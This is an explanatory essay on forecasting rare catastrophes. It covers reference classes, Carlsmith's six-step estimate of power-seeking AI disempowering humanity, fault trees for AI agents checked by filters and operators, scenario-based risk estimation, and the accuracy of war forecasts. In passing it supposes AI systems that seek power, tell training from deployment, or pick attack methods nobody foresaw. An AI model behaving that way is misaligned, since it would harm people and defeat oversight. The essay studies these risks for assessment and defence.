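In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complains that people now use “outside view” for too many things, including extrapolating trends, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for bias by intuition, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He estimates that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class. People then give the other methods unearned credibility, based on the evidence for reference classes. Kokotajlo still wants people to use reference classes, but to name the method they are using. He also distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which has fewer cases and looser similarities.

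A reviewer on the forum where the essay appeared thought that banning the phrase went too far, since people misuse plenty of useful words. Another commenter defended the distinction, arguing that outside-view arguments rely on patterns and inside-view arguments on mechanisms. That is a reasonable way to sort arguments, but arguments from patterns aren't all equally reliable. A pattern in 258 transport projects is much better evidence than a pattern in two economic revolutions.

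### What might an AI catastrophe resemble?

In 2023, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for AI in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. He looked for base rates for two outcomes of AI that surpasses humans, human extinction and AI takeover. He measured takeover as the share of humanity's resources that AI would control. The table gives his estimates for the first fifty years.

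| Class | What he counted | Lowest to highest | Average | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Other species that die out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | AI may not harm humans the way hunters harm animals |
| Newly capable species | Resources taken from other species | Almost 0 to 50% | 6.0% | Same as above |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and pandemics | Human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% | Most of these threats don't pursue goals |
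| Threatening inventions | Human extinction | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% | No invention has caused it, so the starting belief supplies the number |
| AI systems so far | Incidents that kill 8 billion people | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% | Few deaths, and no curve fits them |
| Consumer products | Serious defects | 2 in 10 billion to 58.5% | 2.3% | A recall is not a catastrophe |
| Governments and companies | Share of resources controlled | 4.7% to 50% | 20% | They consist of people, who share in what they control |
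| AI's role in the economy | Work or output automated | 52% to 69% | 58% | Simple extrapolation of current trends |

All the averages are weighted except the last. Freitas-Groff gives an average of 30.5% for automation, but the seven figures it is based on are all above 50%, so the table uses their simple average instead.

In the class of newly capable species, most of the spread in estimates comes from the choice of which species to include. Half of all species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out soon after humans reached them, so the rate is 50% if humans are the only members of the class. Freitas-Groff also considered counting all eight species of great apes. As far as he knew, the other seven wiped out nothing, so the average falls to 6.25%. Including all 450 species of primates lowers it to 0.11%, even though the evidence about extinct animals is the same.

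For products, the range of failure rates depends on what counts as a failure. At the high end, manufacturers recalled 58.5% of car models within fifty years of production. At the low end, Freitas-Groff took the 0.021% of meat that producers recalled and assumed that each recall carried a one-in-a-million risk of death. The car rate is nearly three billion times the resulting rate for meat. Steinhardt's catastrophe rates avoid this problem because he counted only events that killed a fixed share of humanity.

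No invention has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff applied the Jeffreys prior to past inventions that might have done so. His estimate of the chance of extinction within ten years of a threatening invention was 4.5% when he grouped the inventions into about ten categories and 0.5% when he counted about 90 separately. Lumping all explosives together would therefore make the next invention look more dangerous than counting each explosive separately, even though the historical record is the same.

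Freitas-Groff concluded that his reference classes support a chance of extinction by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, and an expected share of between 5% and 60% for takeover. He still found the exercise useful for showing what a forecaster has to believe to reach an extreme number. Only the effect of humans on large animals gives an extinction chance of around 50% or more, so anyone who starts that high from reference classes is relying on the example of one species.

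### What might a milestone resemble?

Transformative milestones have better comparison classes, because inventions have transformed the world before. Freitas-Groff estimated the chance that a new invention would do so as

(0.5 + past transformations) / (1 + past inventions)

with transformations on the scale of writing or the Industrial Revolution. If the denominator is every major invention in history, the chance within fifty years is 1.25%. If it is only the inventions that might have looked transformative in advance, the chance is 17.8%. The higher figure seems more relevant to AI, which many people already expect to transform the world. But somebody has to decide which inventions looked promising at the time, and it is hard to do that without being influenced by what happened next.

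Another class consists of sudden increases in economic growth. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2000 that world output had grown in three stages, which he called hunting, farming and industry, with growth in each about a hundred times faster than in the one before. That gives two shifts in about 12,000 years, or a 0.8% chance of another in any fifty years. Hanson also noticed that output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each stage, or about eight doublings. World output now doubles about every 20 years, so fifty years contain two and a half doublings. At one shift per eight doublings, the chance of another shift in fifty years is 27%.

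Some forecasters treat AGI as a difficult goal that researchers are deliberately pursuing, like a proof of a famous conjecture. Davidson used notable conjectures as one of the reference classes for his first-trial probability. The research group AI Impacts found that half of the conjectures people remember as notable are resolved within about 100 years, which implies a 29% chance of resolving one within fifty years.

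AI Impacts also studied how often technology advances in jumps. Its researchers examined 38 historical trends and found ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, that clearly brought more than a century of progress at the previous rate all at once. About a third of the trends contained such a jump.

| Class | Chance in 50 years | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Major inventions that prove transformative | 1.25% or 17.8% | Hindsight affects which inventions seem to have looked promising |
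| Shifts in economic growth | 0.8% or 27% | Only two cases |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 29% | Easy conjectures never became famous, and people worked on these without AI |
| Jumps in a technical trend | No yearly rate, but a third of trends had one | The researchers looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps |

The highest chance is about 35 times the lowest, and growth shifts alone account for nearly all of that spread because their estimate depends on whether time is measured in years or in doublings of output. Davidson's estimates similarly depended on whether he counted calendar years or computing power. The classes also apply to different questions. Jumps are evidence about how suddenly a milestone might arrive if it arrives at all, while the figure for inventions assumes that the invention already exists.

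### Choosing, averaging and weighting

One way to deal with the spread is to choose the closest class, as Reichenbach advised. But future AI may be closest to today's AI systems in how it works, to humans in what it can do, and to nuclear weapons in how governments treat it. Critics call the resulting argument "reference class tennis", because each side keeps answering the other with its own preferred class. Freitas-Groff accepts the description but thinks the argument is still worth having, since some classes are more plausible than others.

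Another way is to average the classes' rates, but the result depends on the kind of average. Freitas-Groff's weighted arithmetic mean for extinction within fifty years is 3.75%. His weighted geometric mean, calculated by multiplying odds instead of adding probabilities, is 0.03%, more than a hundred times lower. Two of his rates for newly capable species, 50% and 0.11%, illustrate the difference. Their arithmetic mean is about 25%. Their odds are 1 to 1 and roughly 1 to 900, and the geometric mean of those odds is 1 to 30, or a probability of about 3%.

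Different reference classes give competing estimates of a single rate, like the curves fitted to war sizes, so the arithmetic mean is the better way to combine them for the same reason. Some forecasters favour the geometric mean, but for combining the judgements of several people.

The third way is to give more weight to classes that resemble AI more closely. Suppose a forecaster gives a weight of 10% to humans alone, 30% to great apes and 60% to primates:

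0.10 × 50% + 0.30 × 6.25% + 0.60 × 0.11% = 6.9%

Humans contribute 5 of the 6.9 percentage points. If the forecaster moves half of the weight on humans to primates, the estimate falls to 4.4%. The estimate is almost the same whether the rate for primates is 0.11% or 0.2%, so the forecaster should spend nearly all of the effort on deciding how much weight to give humans.

Partial pooling does something similar for wars, but there the data help to set the weights, whereas the weights for AI come from judgement. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that the problem becomes easier when someone makes many predictions at once, though it remains unsolved for a single case. If a thousand consumptive Englishmen moved to Madeira, their doctors would soon learn which of Venn's statistics was the better guide. We can't compare reference classes for AGI this way, because nobody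 can repeat the development of AGI many times and count the results.

### Would the name change the prediction?

The test from the pooling dispute, whether a case's name adds anything to the prediction, also applies here. If a biologist had to predict how many large animals would die out after a new species of great ape reached an island, learning that the ape was human and not an orangutan would completely change her answer. The great apes therefore aren't exchangeable, and the 6.25% average describes neither humans nor orangutans.

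Freitas-Groff reports that humans seem to have wiped out 62% to 80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. Taking the midpoints, the share lost was about four times as high where humans arrived suddenly. A forecaster could therefore use suddenness as a variable and ask whether AI's abilities will grow faster than people can adapt to them. There is already evidence on that question.

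The test is less helpful for inventions. Someone who learns that a threatening invention is AGI rather than a chemical weapon would probably change their estimate, because AGI could pursue goals and copy itself. No past invention has done both, so there is no record of how much these abilities matter. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who criticise such forecasts, conclude that no past events are similar enough to give a probability of extinction from AI.

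### Asking language models for several classes

People increasingly use language models to make forecasts, and a model can list a dozen reference classes in seconds. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested whether asking for several classes improves forecasts. They gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 100 questions whose answers became known after the models' training data ended. They compared a plain request for a probability with 37 other prompts, including one that told the model to consider multiple reference classes.

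The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts as the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The models averaged between 0.21 and 0.23. Asking them for several reference classes lowered the score by only 0.004, which could easily be due to chance. Telling them to start from the historical frequency of similar events lowered it by 0.011, but this gain was statistically significant only in a simpler analysis that ignored the repeated use of the same questions and models. Telling them to use Bayesian reasoning made their forecasts clearly worse, raising the score by 0.03.

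In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the more promising prompts and added OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. No combination reliably beat the plain request. The models may already have considered base rates without being asked, or they may have chosen poor ones. The accuracy scores don't show which explanation is right.

The models are now two years old, and the questions were easier to classify than any question about AGI. One asked whether a French weather station would be warmer on 15 December than a week earlier, and anyone could estimate the chance of that from past Decembers. The experiment therefore shows that a short instruction does little to improve such forecasts, but it did not test the harder task of deciding what an unprecedented event resembles.

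## What can a single case or a causal account tell us?

When no class of past events fits well, a forecaster can still study how a single event came about, or work out step by step how a future one might. Gavin preferred historical research on nuclear crises because it can trace the decisions made during a single crisis. But a convincing story can be wrong, and scholars who study a few cases closely have developed several ways to check their explanations.

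### Comparing a few wars

Alexander George and Andrew Bennett's 2005 textbook, *Case Studies and Theory Development in the Social Sciences*, describes a method called "structured, focused comparison", in which the researcher asks the same questions about every case and ignores whatever doesn't bear on them. For nuclear crises, the questions might be what each leader thought the other wanted, who could fire a weapon without permission, and what made the losing side back down. Without a fixed list, a historian might discuss unauthorised launches only in the crisis where one nearly happened, and readers couldn't tell whether the other crises were safer or less closely studied.

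A large project of this kind grew out of a dispute at the World Bank. The economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler had fitted a statistical model of civil war to about 40 years of data on countries around the world. They concluded that, for a given level of grievance, the risk of civil war depends most on whether rebels have the opportunity to organise and finance a rebellion, which depends mainly on economic conditions. Critics replied that the model ignored genuine grievances and that only a detailed study of each conflict could show what the statistics missed.

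In *Understanding Civil War*, Collier and Sambanis (2005) responded with 22 case studies covering more than 30 civil wars. The authors applied the same model to each country and asked whether its variables measured what they were supposed to, what the model left out, and which events led to war. Some of the countries avoided war at some point. Kenya, for example, had serious ethnic violence but no full-scale civil war, so researchers can use it to examine what stops violence from growing.

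Sambanis (2004), in *Using Case Studies to Expand Economic Models of Civil War*, drew on 21 case studies and found four weaknesses in the economic models. Some variables poorly measured what they stood for, and the models left out some causes. Countries differed in ways that one equation could not capture. The models also did not make clear how the measured causes produced war.

The last weakness is the hardest to fix with more data of the same kind. Civil wars are more common in poor countries, for at least two possible reasons. Young men with no prospects lose little by joining a rebellion, and poor governments struggle to police remote areas. Either mechanism would give income the same effect in a regression, but the first would be a reason to create jobs and the second a reason to strengthen the state. Researchers studying one country can look for evidence of each by checking who joined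 the rebels and whether the government had any police where the fighting began.

Mozambique shows how a country's own statistics can miss a cause of war. Rhodesia, and later South Africa, supported the rebel movement RENAMO, but figures on Mozambique's income, exports and schools do not reflect that support. In the dispute over pooling, King had asked specialists who thought a country was special to name the variable that made it so, and foreign support for rebels is one such variable.

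Sambanis also objected to treating civil war as a separate phenomenon. He saw it as one phase in a cycle of violence, and thought a theory should explain why people end up in a civil war rather than another kind of organised political violence. We can't learn that from a table that records only whether there was a war each year.

Case studies that suggest a new variable can't also test it, because the researcher chose the variable to fit those cases. Collier, Hoeffler and Sambanis therefore proposed measuring such variables for every country and year and fitting the model again to see whether the hypotheses hold elsewhere.

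### Testing an explanation of one case

Process tracing tests an explanation within a single case by comparing it with evidence about each step of what happened. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera classified the tests by how much a researcher learns when an explanation passes or fails. An explanation must pass a "hoop test" to remain plausible, but other explanations might pass it too. Passing a "smoking gun" test strongly confirms an explanation, but a true explanation can easily fail because the evidence, such as a crucial document, may never have existed.

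For example, when the United States decided in 1965 to send large numbers of ground troops to Vietnam, many American officials compared Vietnam with Korea, where US forces had stopped a communist invasion of the South. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) asked whether such comparisons shaped the decision or only helped officials justify it.

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a piece of evidence on the odds that an explanation is true:

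odds after = odds before × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

Suppose a historian starts with even odds that the Korean analogy shaped the decision. If it did, officials should have brought up Korea in private too, and the historian puts the chance of finding this in the archives at 95%. If officials used the analogy only to persuade others, the chance is perhaps 40%, since they also try to persuade one another in private. Finding private references to Korea multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.40, or 2.4, which raises the probability from 50% to 70%. Finding no such references multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.60, which lowers the probability from 50% to 8%.

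A smoking gun might be a memo in which an official rejects a tempting military option because China entered the Korean War after a similar move. The historian might expect to find such a memo 30% of the time if the analogy mattered and 3% of the time if it didn't.

| Test | Probability before | After finding the evidence | After a thorough search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop: officials discussed Korea in private | 50% | 70% | 8% |
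| Smoking gun: an official rejected an option because of Korea | 50% | 91% | 42% |

The four likelihoods are invented, and in real research they are also matters of judgement. Writing them down lets a critic dispute the 40% without disputing the whole story. The historian should choose them before looking in the archive, or the numbers will tend to favour whatever turns up. Two memos by officials who had just discussed the subject are not independent evidence.

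### Reasoning from one precedent

Khong interviewed senior officials, used newly declassified documents and concluded that the analogies had helped officials decide what kind of problem they faced, how much was at stake and which options might succeed. Three analogies mattered most. Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler in 1938, suggested that retreat would invite further aggression. Korea suggested that American troops could prevent a communist takeover. Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954, suggested that the United States would lose as France had.

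George Ball, the under secretary of state, pressed the comparison with France's war in Vietnam and was overruled. According to American Diplomacy's *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011), the options that had seemed to work in Korea failed in Vietnam, and by then officials had apparently forgotten why they had chosen them. When Clark Clifford became secretary of defense in 1968, he found that nobody could explain the strategy.

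Vietnam itself then became an analogy. Hornstein's *Afghanistanization* (2021) examines why the Obama administration favoured it when thinking about Afghanistan, and quotes Khong's finding that leaders tend to choose analogies for their "superficial similarities" to the new situation. People also use cases that come easily to mind, which are usually recent or dramatic.

An analogy is a reference class with one member, so it doesn't show how much outcomes vary. An official who lists Korea, Dien Bien Phu and several other foreign interventions, instead of thinking only of Korea, can see that they ended differently and ask why. People who expect AI to develop as nuclear weapons did are also relying on one case. Their comparison is most useful when they say which shared feature matters. For example, if governments controlled nuclear weapons partly because enriched uranium is hard to make, the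 question for AI is whether any ingredient is equally hard to obtain.

### Disasters that almost happened

When a disaster has never occurred, researchers can study occasions when it nearly did. Beard and colleagues discuss a proposal by the risk analyst Gordon Woo to count near misses along with actual events. If asteroids of a certain size have a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year, there is a 67% chance that a century will pass without a hit. But astronomers can count the asteroids that pass close by. Ignoring gravity, one that passes at random within ten Earth radii of the planet's centre has about a 1 in 100 chance of hitting it, because the Earth's cross-section is a hundredth of that area. Forty such passes in a century would imply a strike rate of 0.4% a year, even if none had hit.

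The calculation works because geometry gives the chance that a near miss becomes a hit. Nothing comparable exists for nuclear war, so counting near misses adds as little as counting crises did. If historians knew of 10 serious false alarms since 1946 and then discovered 10 more, the annual risk estimated with Laplace's rule would rise only from about 1.0% to 1.1%, because alarms would look twice as frequent but twice as many would also have ended without nuclear war. We can learn more from what happened during each alarm than from the number of alarms.

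On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Relations were tense because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, had minutes to decide what to report. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the new satellite system. Ground radar showed no missiles. He reported a false alarm, although he later said he had been far from certain. Investigators traced the signals to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

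Some people see this as evidence of danger because a machine failed at a terrible moment and the correct report depended on one man's judgement. Another officer might have followed the instructions and reported an attack. The incident also revealed a way for war to start that few people would have listed beforehand, through an unlucky combination of clouds, sunlight and a satellite's position, without a hostile decision by anyone.

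Some people see Petrov's case as evidence that safeguards held. They argue that the Soviet Union had put a person between the satellites and the leadership so that somebody could question a strange signal. Even if Petrov had reported an attack, senior officers and political leaders would still have had to believe the warning without confirmation from radar and order a launch.

The two readings give the same account of what Petrov did but differ on what would have happened if he had reported an attack. Suppose there was an even chance that another officer would have reported one. If the high command would then have accepted the warning 10% of the time, and the leaders would have launched 20% of the time after that, the incident carried a 1% chance of war. If the last two figures were both 50%, it carried a 12.5% chance. Better evidence about Soviet procedures could narrow this range in a way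 that a longer list of incidents could not. Such evidence might show whether commanders required radar confirmation and how they had treated earlier false alarms.

When a reviewer stops an AI agent from doing something harmful, investigators should record which other barriers remained, whether those barriers worked independently of the reviewer, and whether anyone had tested them.

### Six steps to catastrophe

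A forecaster can break up a future event in the same way and multiply the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on those before it. Joseph Carlsmith, then also a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) to estimate the chance that by 2070 humans would permanently lose control of the world to AI systems they had built. His threshold was an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, not necessarily extinction.

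The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, based on a reasonably accurate understanding of what gaining power over people would allow the systems to do.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
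| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

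Carlsmith gave reasons for each number. He put the fourth step at 65% rather than higher partly because he expected smaller failures to serve as warnings, and because companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid disasters that cost trillions of dollars. He put the fifth at only 40% because $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far short of the defeat of humanity.

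In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He can't have done this just by becoming more confident that powerful AI was coming, because the product of the steps in the table would be only 9.9% even if the first two were certain. He must also have raised the probability of a later step or given more weight to routes outside the list.

Carlsmith warned readers not to rely on his estimate. When he tried low and high values for every step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Small errors compound because the estimate is a product of six numbers. Making each of the first five 20% higher would multiply the result by about 2.5.

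### What can go wrong with a chain

One problem is that people find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that advanced AI is hard to control. If it is hard, each of three steps has an 80% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. The average for each step is 45%, and multiplying the three averages gives 9%. But the correct answer is the average of 51.2% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), which is nearly 26%. Once the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the second step should get 72%, and once that has happened too, the third should get 79%. A forecaster who gives all three 45% is right to multiply but wrong to treat the steps as independent, because they share a cause.

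The number of steps can also affect the answer. People are reluctant to call anything 99% likely, so a critic can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, while ten at 99% give 90%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". To check for it, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was weak reassurance because he was already used to thinking in terms of his original six steps. Using fewer steps can also mislead, since one vague claim can hide several conditions that must all hold.

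The chain also leaves out other routes to catastrophe. Someone might deploy a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong commercial incentive, or a system that lacks one of the three properties might still seek power. Carlsmith therefore regarded the product as a lower bound for catastrophes of this type and thought the missing scenarios might add one or two percentage points. He did not count disasters in which people use AI to seize power.

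These objections mostly imply that the estimate is too low, but Carlsmith had two doubts that suggest it is too high. His scenario is a very specific vision of the future, and such visions are usually wrong. He also works and socialises mainly with people who worry about AI, which probably affects which arguments seem strong to him. Neither doubt applies to a particular step, so a forecaster who only multiplies the probabilities of the steps will leave them out.

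Carlsmith's decomposition is more useful for locating disagreements than for producing the final number. Two people whose estimates are 1% and 40% may find that they disagree only about the third step, how hard it is to build safe systems, and then look for evidence on that. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) pairs Carlsmith's premises with narrower claims that researchers can investigate, such as whether some AI systems will distinguish training from use.

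Even a shared model doesn't guarantee similar answers. Beard and colleagues report that two teams used the same two-step model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory work on influenza, and their results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Nearly all of the difference came from the numbers the teams assigned to the steps.

### Fault trees and shared failures

Engineers use a more elaborate version of this reasoning, called probabilistic risk assessment. They start with a failure and work backwards through its possible causes in a fault tree. An "and" gate in the tree means that several things must all go wrong, so their probabilities multiply, while an "or" gate means that any one of them is enough. Unlike a single chain, a tree can include several routes to the same failure.

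Suppose an AI agent helps run a power grid. In a given year there is a 10% chance that it malfunctions and issues a dangerous command, and a 5% chance that an attacker makes it do so. The "or" gate puts the chance of a dangerous command at 1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 14.5%. An automatic filter misses 10% of dangerous commands, and so does the human operator who checks them afterwards. If the two checks are independent, the chance that a dangerous command reaches the grid is 14.5% × 10% × 10%, or about 0.15% a year.

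But the operator may rely on a summary written by the same AI model that runs the filter. If the operator then misses 80% of the commands that the filter missed, the annual risk rises to 1.2%, eight times as high, even though neither check has become worse on average over all the commands it could see. Standard fault trees handle such shared failures badly. Beard and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, which attach probabilities to the connections between parts of a system, but these are harder to build because someone has to estimate every connection. When data are scarce, the results depend heavily on those estimates.

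In 2025 Anna Katariina Wisakanto, Joe Rogero and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment to general-purpose AI. Assessors start with a system's capabilities, knowledge and available tools, and trace how these could lead to harm in the wider world. For each route to harm, they record ranges for likelihood and severity, and the assumptions behind both. For the worst harms those ranges still come from judgement, so the main gain is that a critic can find an assumption, change it and see how the result changes.

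The nuclear industry has used the method for much longer. The US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. It also found that small leaks and human mistakes were more likely to cause a meltdown than the large pipe breaks that had worried regulators. An expert review in 1978 concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its numbers. The next year, a stuck valve and a series of operator errors caused a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study had identified the likely causes of a meltdown more reliably than it had estimated the frequency.

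Reactor engineers had records of how often valves stick and pumps fail. AI developers can measure some equivalents, such as how often a filter misses a known attack, but they have no records for the later steps, in which a failure spreads through society.

### Dark speculation

A fault tree includes only the failures that its builders thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) regard this as the main obstacle to estimating catastrophic risk from AI. They divide possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. Because assigning probabilities makes sense only for the first two groups, they propose a procedure for moving disasters out of the third.

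It is based on an exercise in which the US Treasury, under a federal terrorism insurance programme, asked American insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb exploded at a particular corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and spread radioactive caesium. No such attack has ever happened, but the description included the amount of explosive, the wind speed and the neighbourhoods downwind.

In dark speculation, one group writes a detailed scenario like this for AI, and a separate group of experienced underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. The organisers combine these estimates with those for past disasters, publish the scenario and the revised total, and start again with a new scenario. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and leaves traces in 20 New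 York subway cars, which carry 5,000 people before the authorities close the system.

For each scenario the expected yearly loss is

λ × ξ

where λ is the expected number of such events a year and ξ is the average loss from each. If the underwriters thought that attacks like the one on the subway would happen once in 1,000 years and cost $20 billion, the expected loss would be $20 million a year. An analyst who looks only at past events would usually leave this out. If that analyst had a 25% chance of thinking of the scenario anyway, the average omission would be $15 million a year.

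Carpenter and colleagues use a more general version of this calculation to show that analysts who don't speculate underestimate the expected loss. But they measure the underestimate against the total that speculation produces, so they don't prove that this total is closer to the truth. Their model also assumes that any errors in the underwriters' loss estimates are random and average out to zero, which is generous for events that nobody has seen.

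They do consider what happens if people become too frightened. If both the scenario writers and the underwriters exaggerate, one alarming scenario could push the total past the point at which a regulator would ban a technology, and an analyst who had never heard the scenario would have made a better decision. Keeping the groups separate is meant to prevent this, because underwriters who didn't write the scenario have less reason to believe it. The precaution is sensible, but it fails if both groups read the same alarming articles.

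The terrorism exercise is a weaker precedent than it appears, because the Treasury mainly wanted to know how large the losses would be, which insurers can estimate from the value of the buildings downwind. Estimating how often terrorists will set off such a bomb is much harder, and the exercise offers little evidence that underwriters can do it.

Another difficulty is that adding details such as the street corner, the wind and the date makes a scenario less likely, but often makes it feel more probable. An underwriter has to estimate the rate for the whole family of attacks that the scenario represents. Otherwise, the underwriter would count the same risk twice when two scenarios belong to the same family. Deciding where one family ends and another begins raises the reference class problem again.

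Carpenter and colleagues list further limits. Their model assumes that disasters arrive independently, but one successful attack may inspire others, and a power grid failure may spread to financial markets. Scenario writers tend to imagine events that resemble what they already know. Publishing scenarios may help terrorists. An AI system trying to cause harm might choose a method that nobody had written about.

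The scenarios can be useful even if the probability estimates are inaccurate. The subway story has several points where somebody could have stopped the attack, such as when the terrorist asked for the recipe or used the laboratory. A company or government can strengthen defences at those points without knowing whether such an attack would happen once in 100 years or once in 10,000.

### From routes to rates

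A single case can prove that a route to disaster exists. A Soviet false alarm in 1983 showed that sunlight reflected off clouds can cause a satellite system to warn of a missile attack. But to estimate how often such a route leads to disaster, we also need data on the occasions when nothing went wrong, and investigators rarely collect it.

Suppose investigators study 20 serious AI incidents and find that in 15 of them the operator had switched off a safeguard. Interviews might confirm that the missing safeguard made a difference in several of them. To estimate whether switching it off raises the risk, and by how much, the investigators would need to check a random sample of deployments that had no incident, as King and Zeng recommended for years of peace in the study of war. If 75% of operators who have had no incident also switch the safeguard off, the comparison gives no sign that doing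 so raises the risk. If only 5% do, switching it off multiplies the odds of an incident by about 57. To turn the odds into a yearly rate, the investigators would also need to know how many deployments there were.

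## How accurate have forecasts of war and of AI been?

The best test of these methods is to publish a forecast before anyone knows the outcome, then compare it with what happened. Conflict researchers have been doing this for about two decades. Large organised tests of AI forecasts are more recent, but AI has advanced so fast that dozens of outcomes are already known.

### Significant variables, poor forecasts

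Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) complained in *The perils of policy by p-value* that the many statistical studies of civil war contained plenty of statistically significant results but gave little accurate guidance about where war would start next. Statistical significance is easy to achieve with thousands of rows of data.

Suppose a dataset covers 10,000 country-years, half of them in mountainous countries. Civil war begins in 2% of the mountainous country-years and 1% of the others, or 100 outbreaks compared with 50. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 tries, so a researcher could report with confidence that mountains double the risk. But a minister who wants to know where war will break out next year learns only that the chance is 2% in mountainous countries and 1% elsewhere, and peace is still the best guess for every country.

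The AUC, short for "area under the curve", is a common measure of how well a model ranks cases. If we pick one case at random in which war began and another in which it didn't, the AUC is the chance that the model gave the first a higher probability, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. In the example, forecasts based on knowing about mountains score only 0.58.

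Ward and colleagues re-examined two of the best-known models of civil war, one by James Fearon and David Laitin and the other by Collier and Hoeffler. They removed variables one at a time and found that losing some highly statistically significant ones barely worsened the predictions. With a probability cutoff of 50%, Fearon and Laitin's model predicted none of the outbreaks, even in the data they had used to build it. This worried Ward and colleagues because advice to governments usually relies on statistical significance and ignores how well the model predicts.

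### What 80% accuracy means

The Political Instability Task Force, which the US government has funded since the mid-1990s, set out to predict political instability. Its study *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) covered outbreaks of civil war and nonviolent collapses of democracy from 1955 to 2003. The model used only a few variables, including the type of government and whether neighbouring countries were at war. Two years ahead, it distinguished the countries that would become unstable from those that would stay stable with more than 80% accuracy.

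A model that is 80% accurate can still give mostly false warnings when instability is rare. Suppose instability begins in 10 of every 1,000 country-years, and a model classifies 80% of both the stable and the unstable cases correctly. It gives a warning for 8 of the 10 unstable cases, but also for 198 of the 990 stable ones, so only 8 of its 206 warnings, or 4%, are correct. Someone who always forecasts stability is right in 99% of cases but never gives a warning. The logit that Beck, King and Zeng tested had a similar problem, because it in effect always forecast peace.

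The model is still much more useful because the countries it flags are about 15 times as likely to become unstable as those it doesn't, so a government with limited money for diplomacy knows where to look first. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this because it depends mostly on the easy cases. Forecasters of rare events therefore report what share of outbreaks they predicted and what share of their warnings were right, or use the AUC. Parus Analytics, a forecasting consultancy, describes the task force's 80% as an AUC. It also reports that superforecasters are about as accurate on political questions as the task force's models.

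Goldstone and colleagues tested their model on years they had not used to build it. In *The Future is a Moving Target*, other researchers later tested the model on more periods and found that its predictive power varied a great deal over time. It peaked in 1995–2004, the years of the original test, and was lower afterwards, only partly because of the Arab uprisings of 2011. A model can predict well on data not used to build it and still do poorly later if the causes of instability change.

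### Wars that continue and wars that begin

Most of the success in conflict forecasting comes from predicting that existing wars will continue. In a hypothetical set of 160 countries, 30 are in civil conflict. Over the next year, three of those conflicts end and three new ones begin in other countries. A forecaster who predicts no change will be right about 154 countries, or 96%, but will miss all six changes.

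Continuing wars are easier to forecast than new ones. A war already under way has armed groups, commanders, supply lines and people with deaths to avenge, and these will probably still be there next month. A war that hasn't started depends on decisions that leaders may not yet have made. Many countries with the same poverty, type of government and quarrels as those that go to war will stay at peace, so forecasters can use these variables to identify a large group of countries at risk, but not to tell which of them will go to war.

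*Can We Predict Armed Conflict?* compares an unusually long forecast with nine years of outcomes, from 2010 to 2018. The political scientist Håvard Hegre and colleagues made the forecast in 2011 and published it in 2013, predicting armed conflict in each country over the following decades. Their predictions were reasonably accurate, and better for major conflicts than for minor ones, but the model missed some broad shifts in which regions had conflict. Forecasters would most like to predict these shifts, since the danger in a country already at war is clear without a model.

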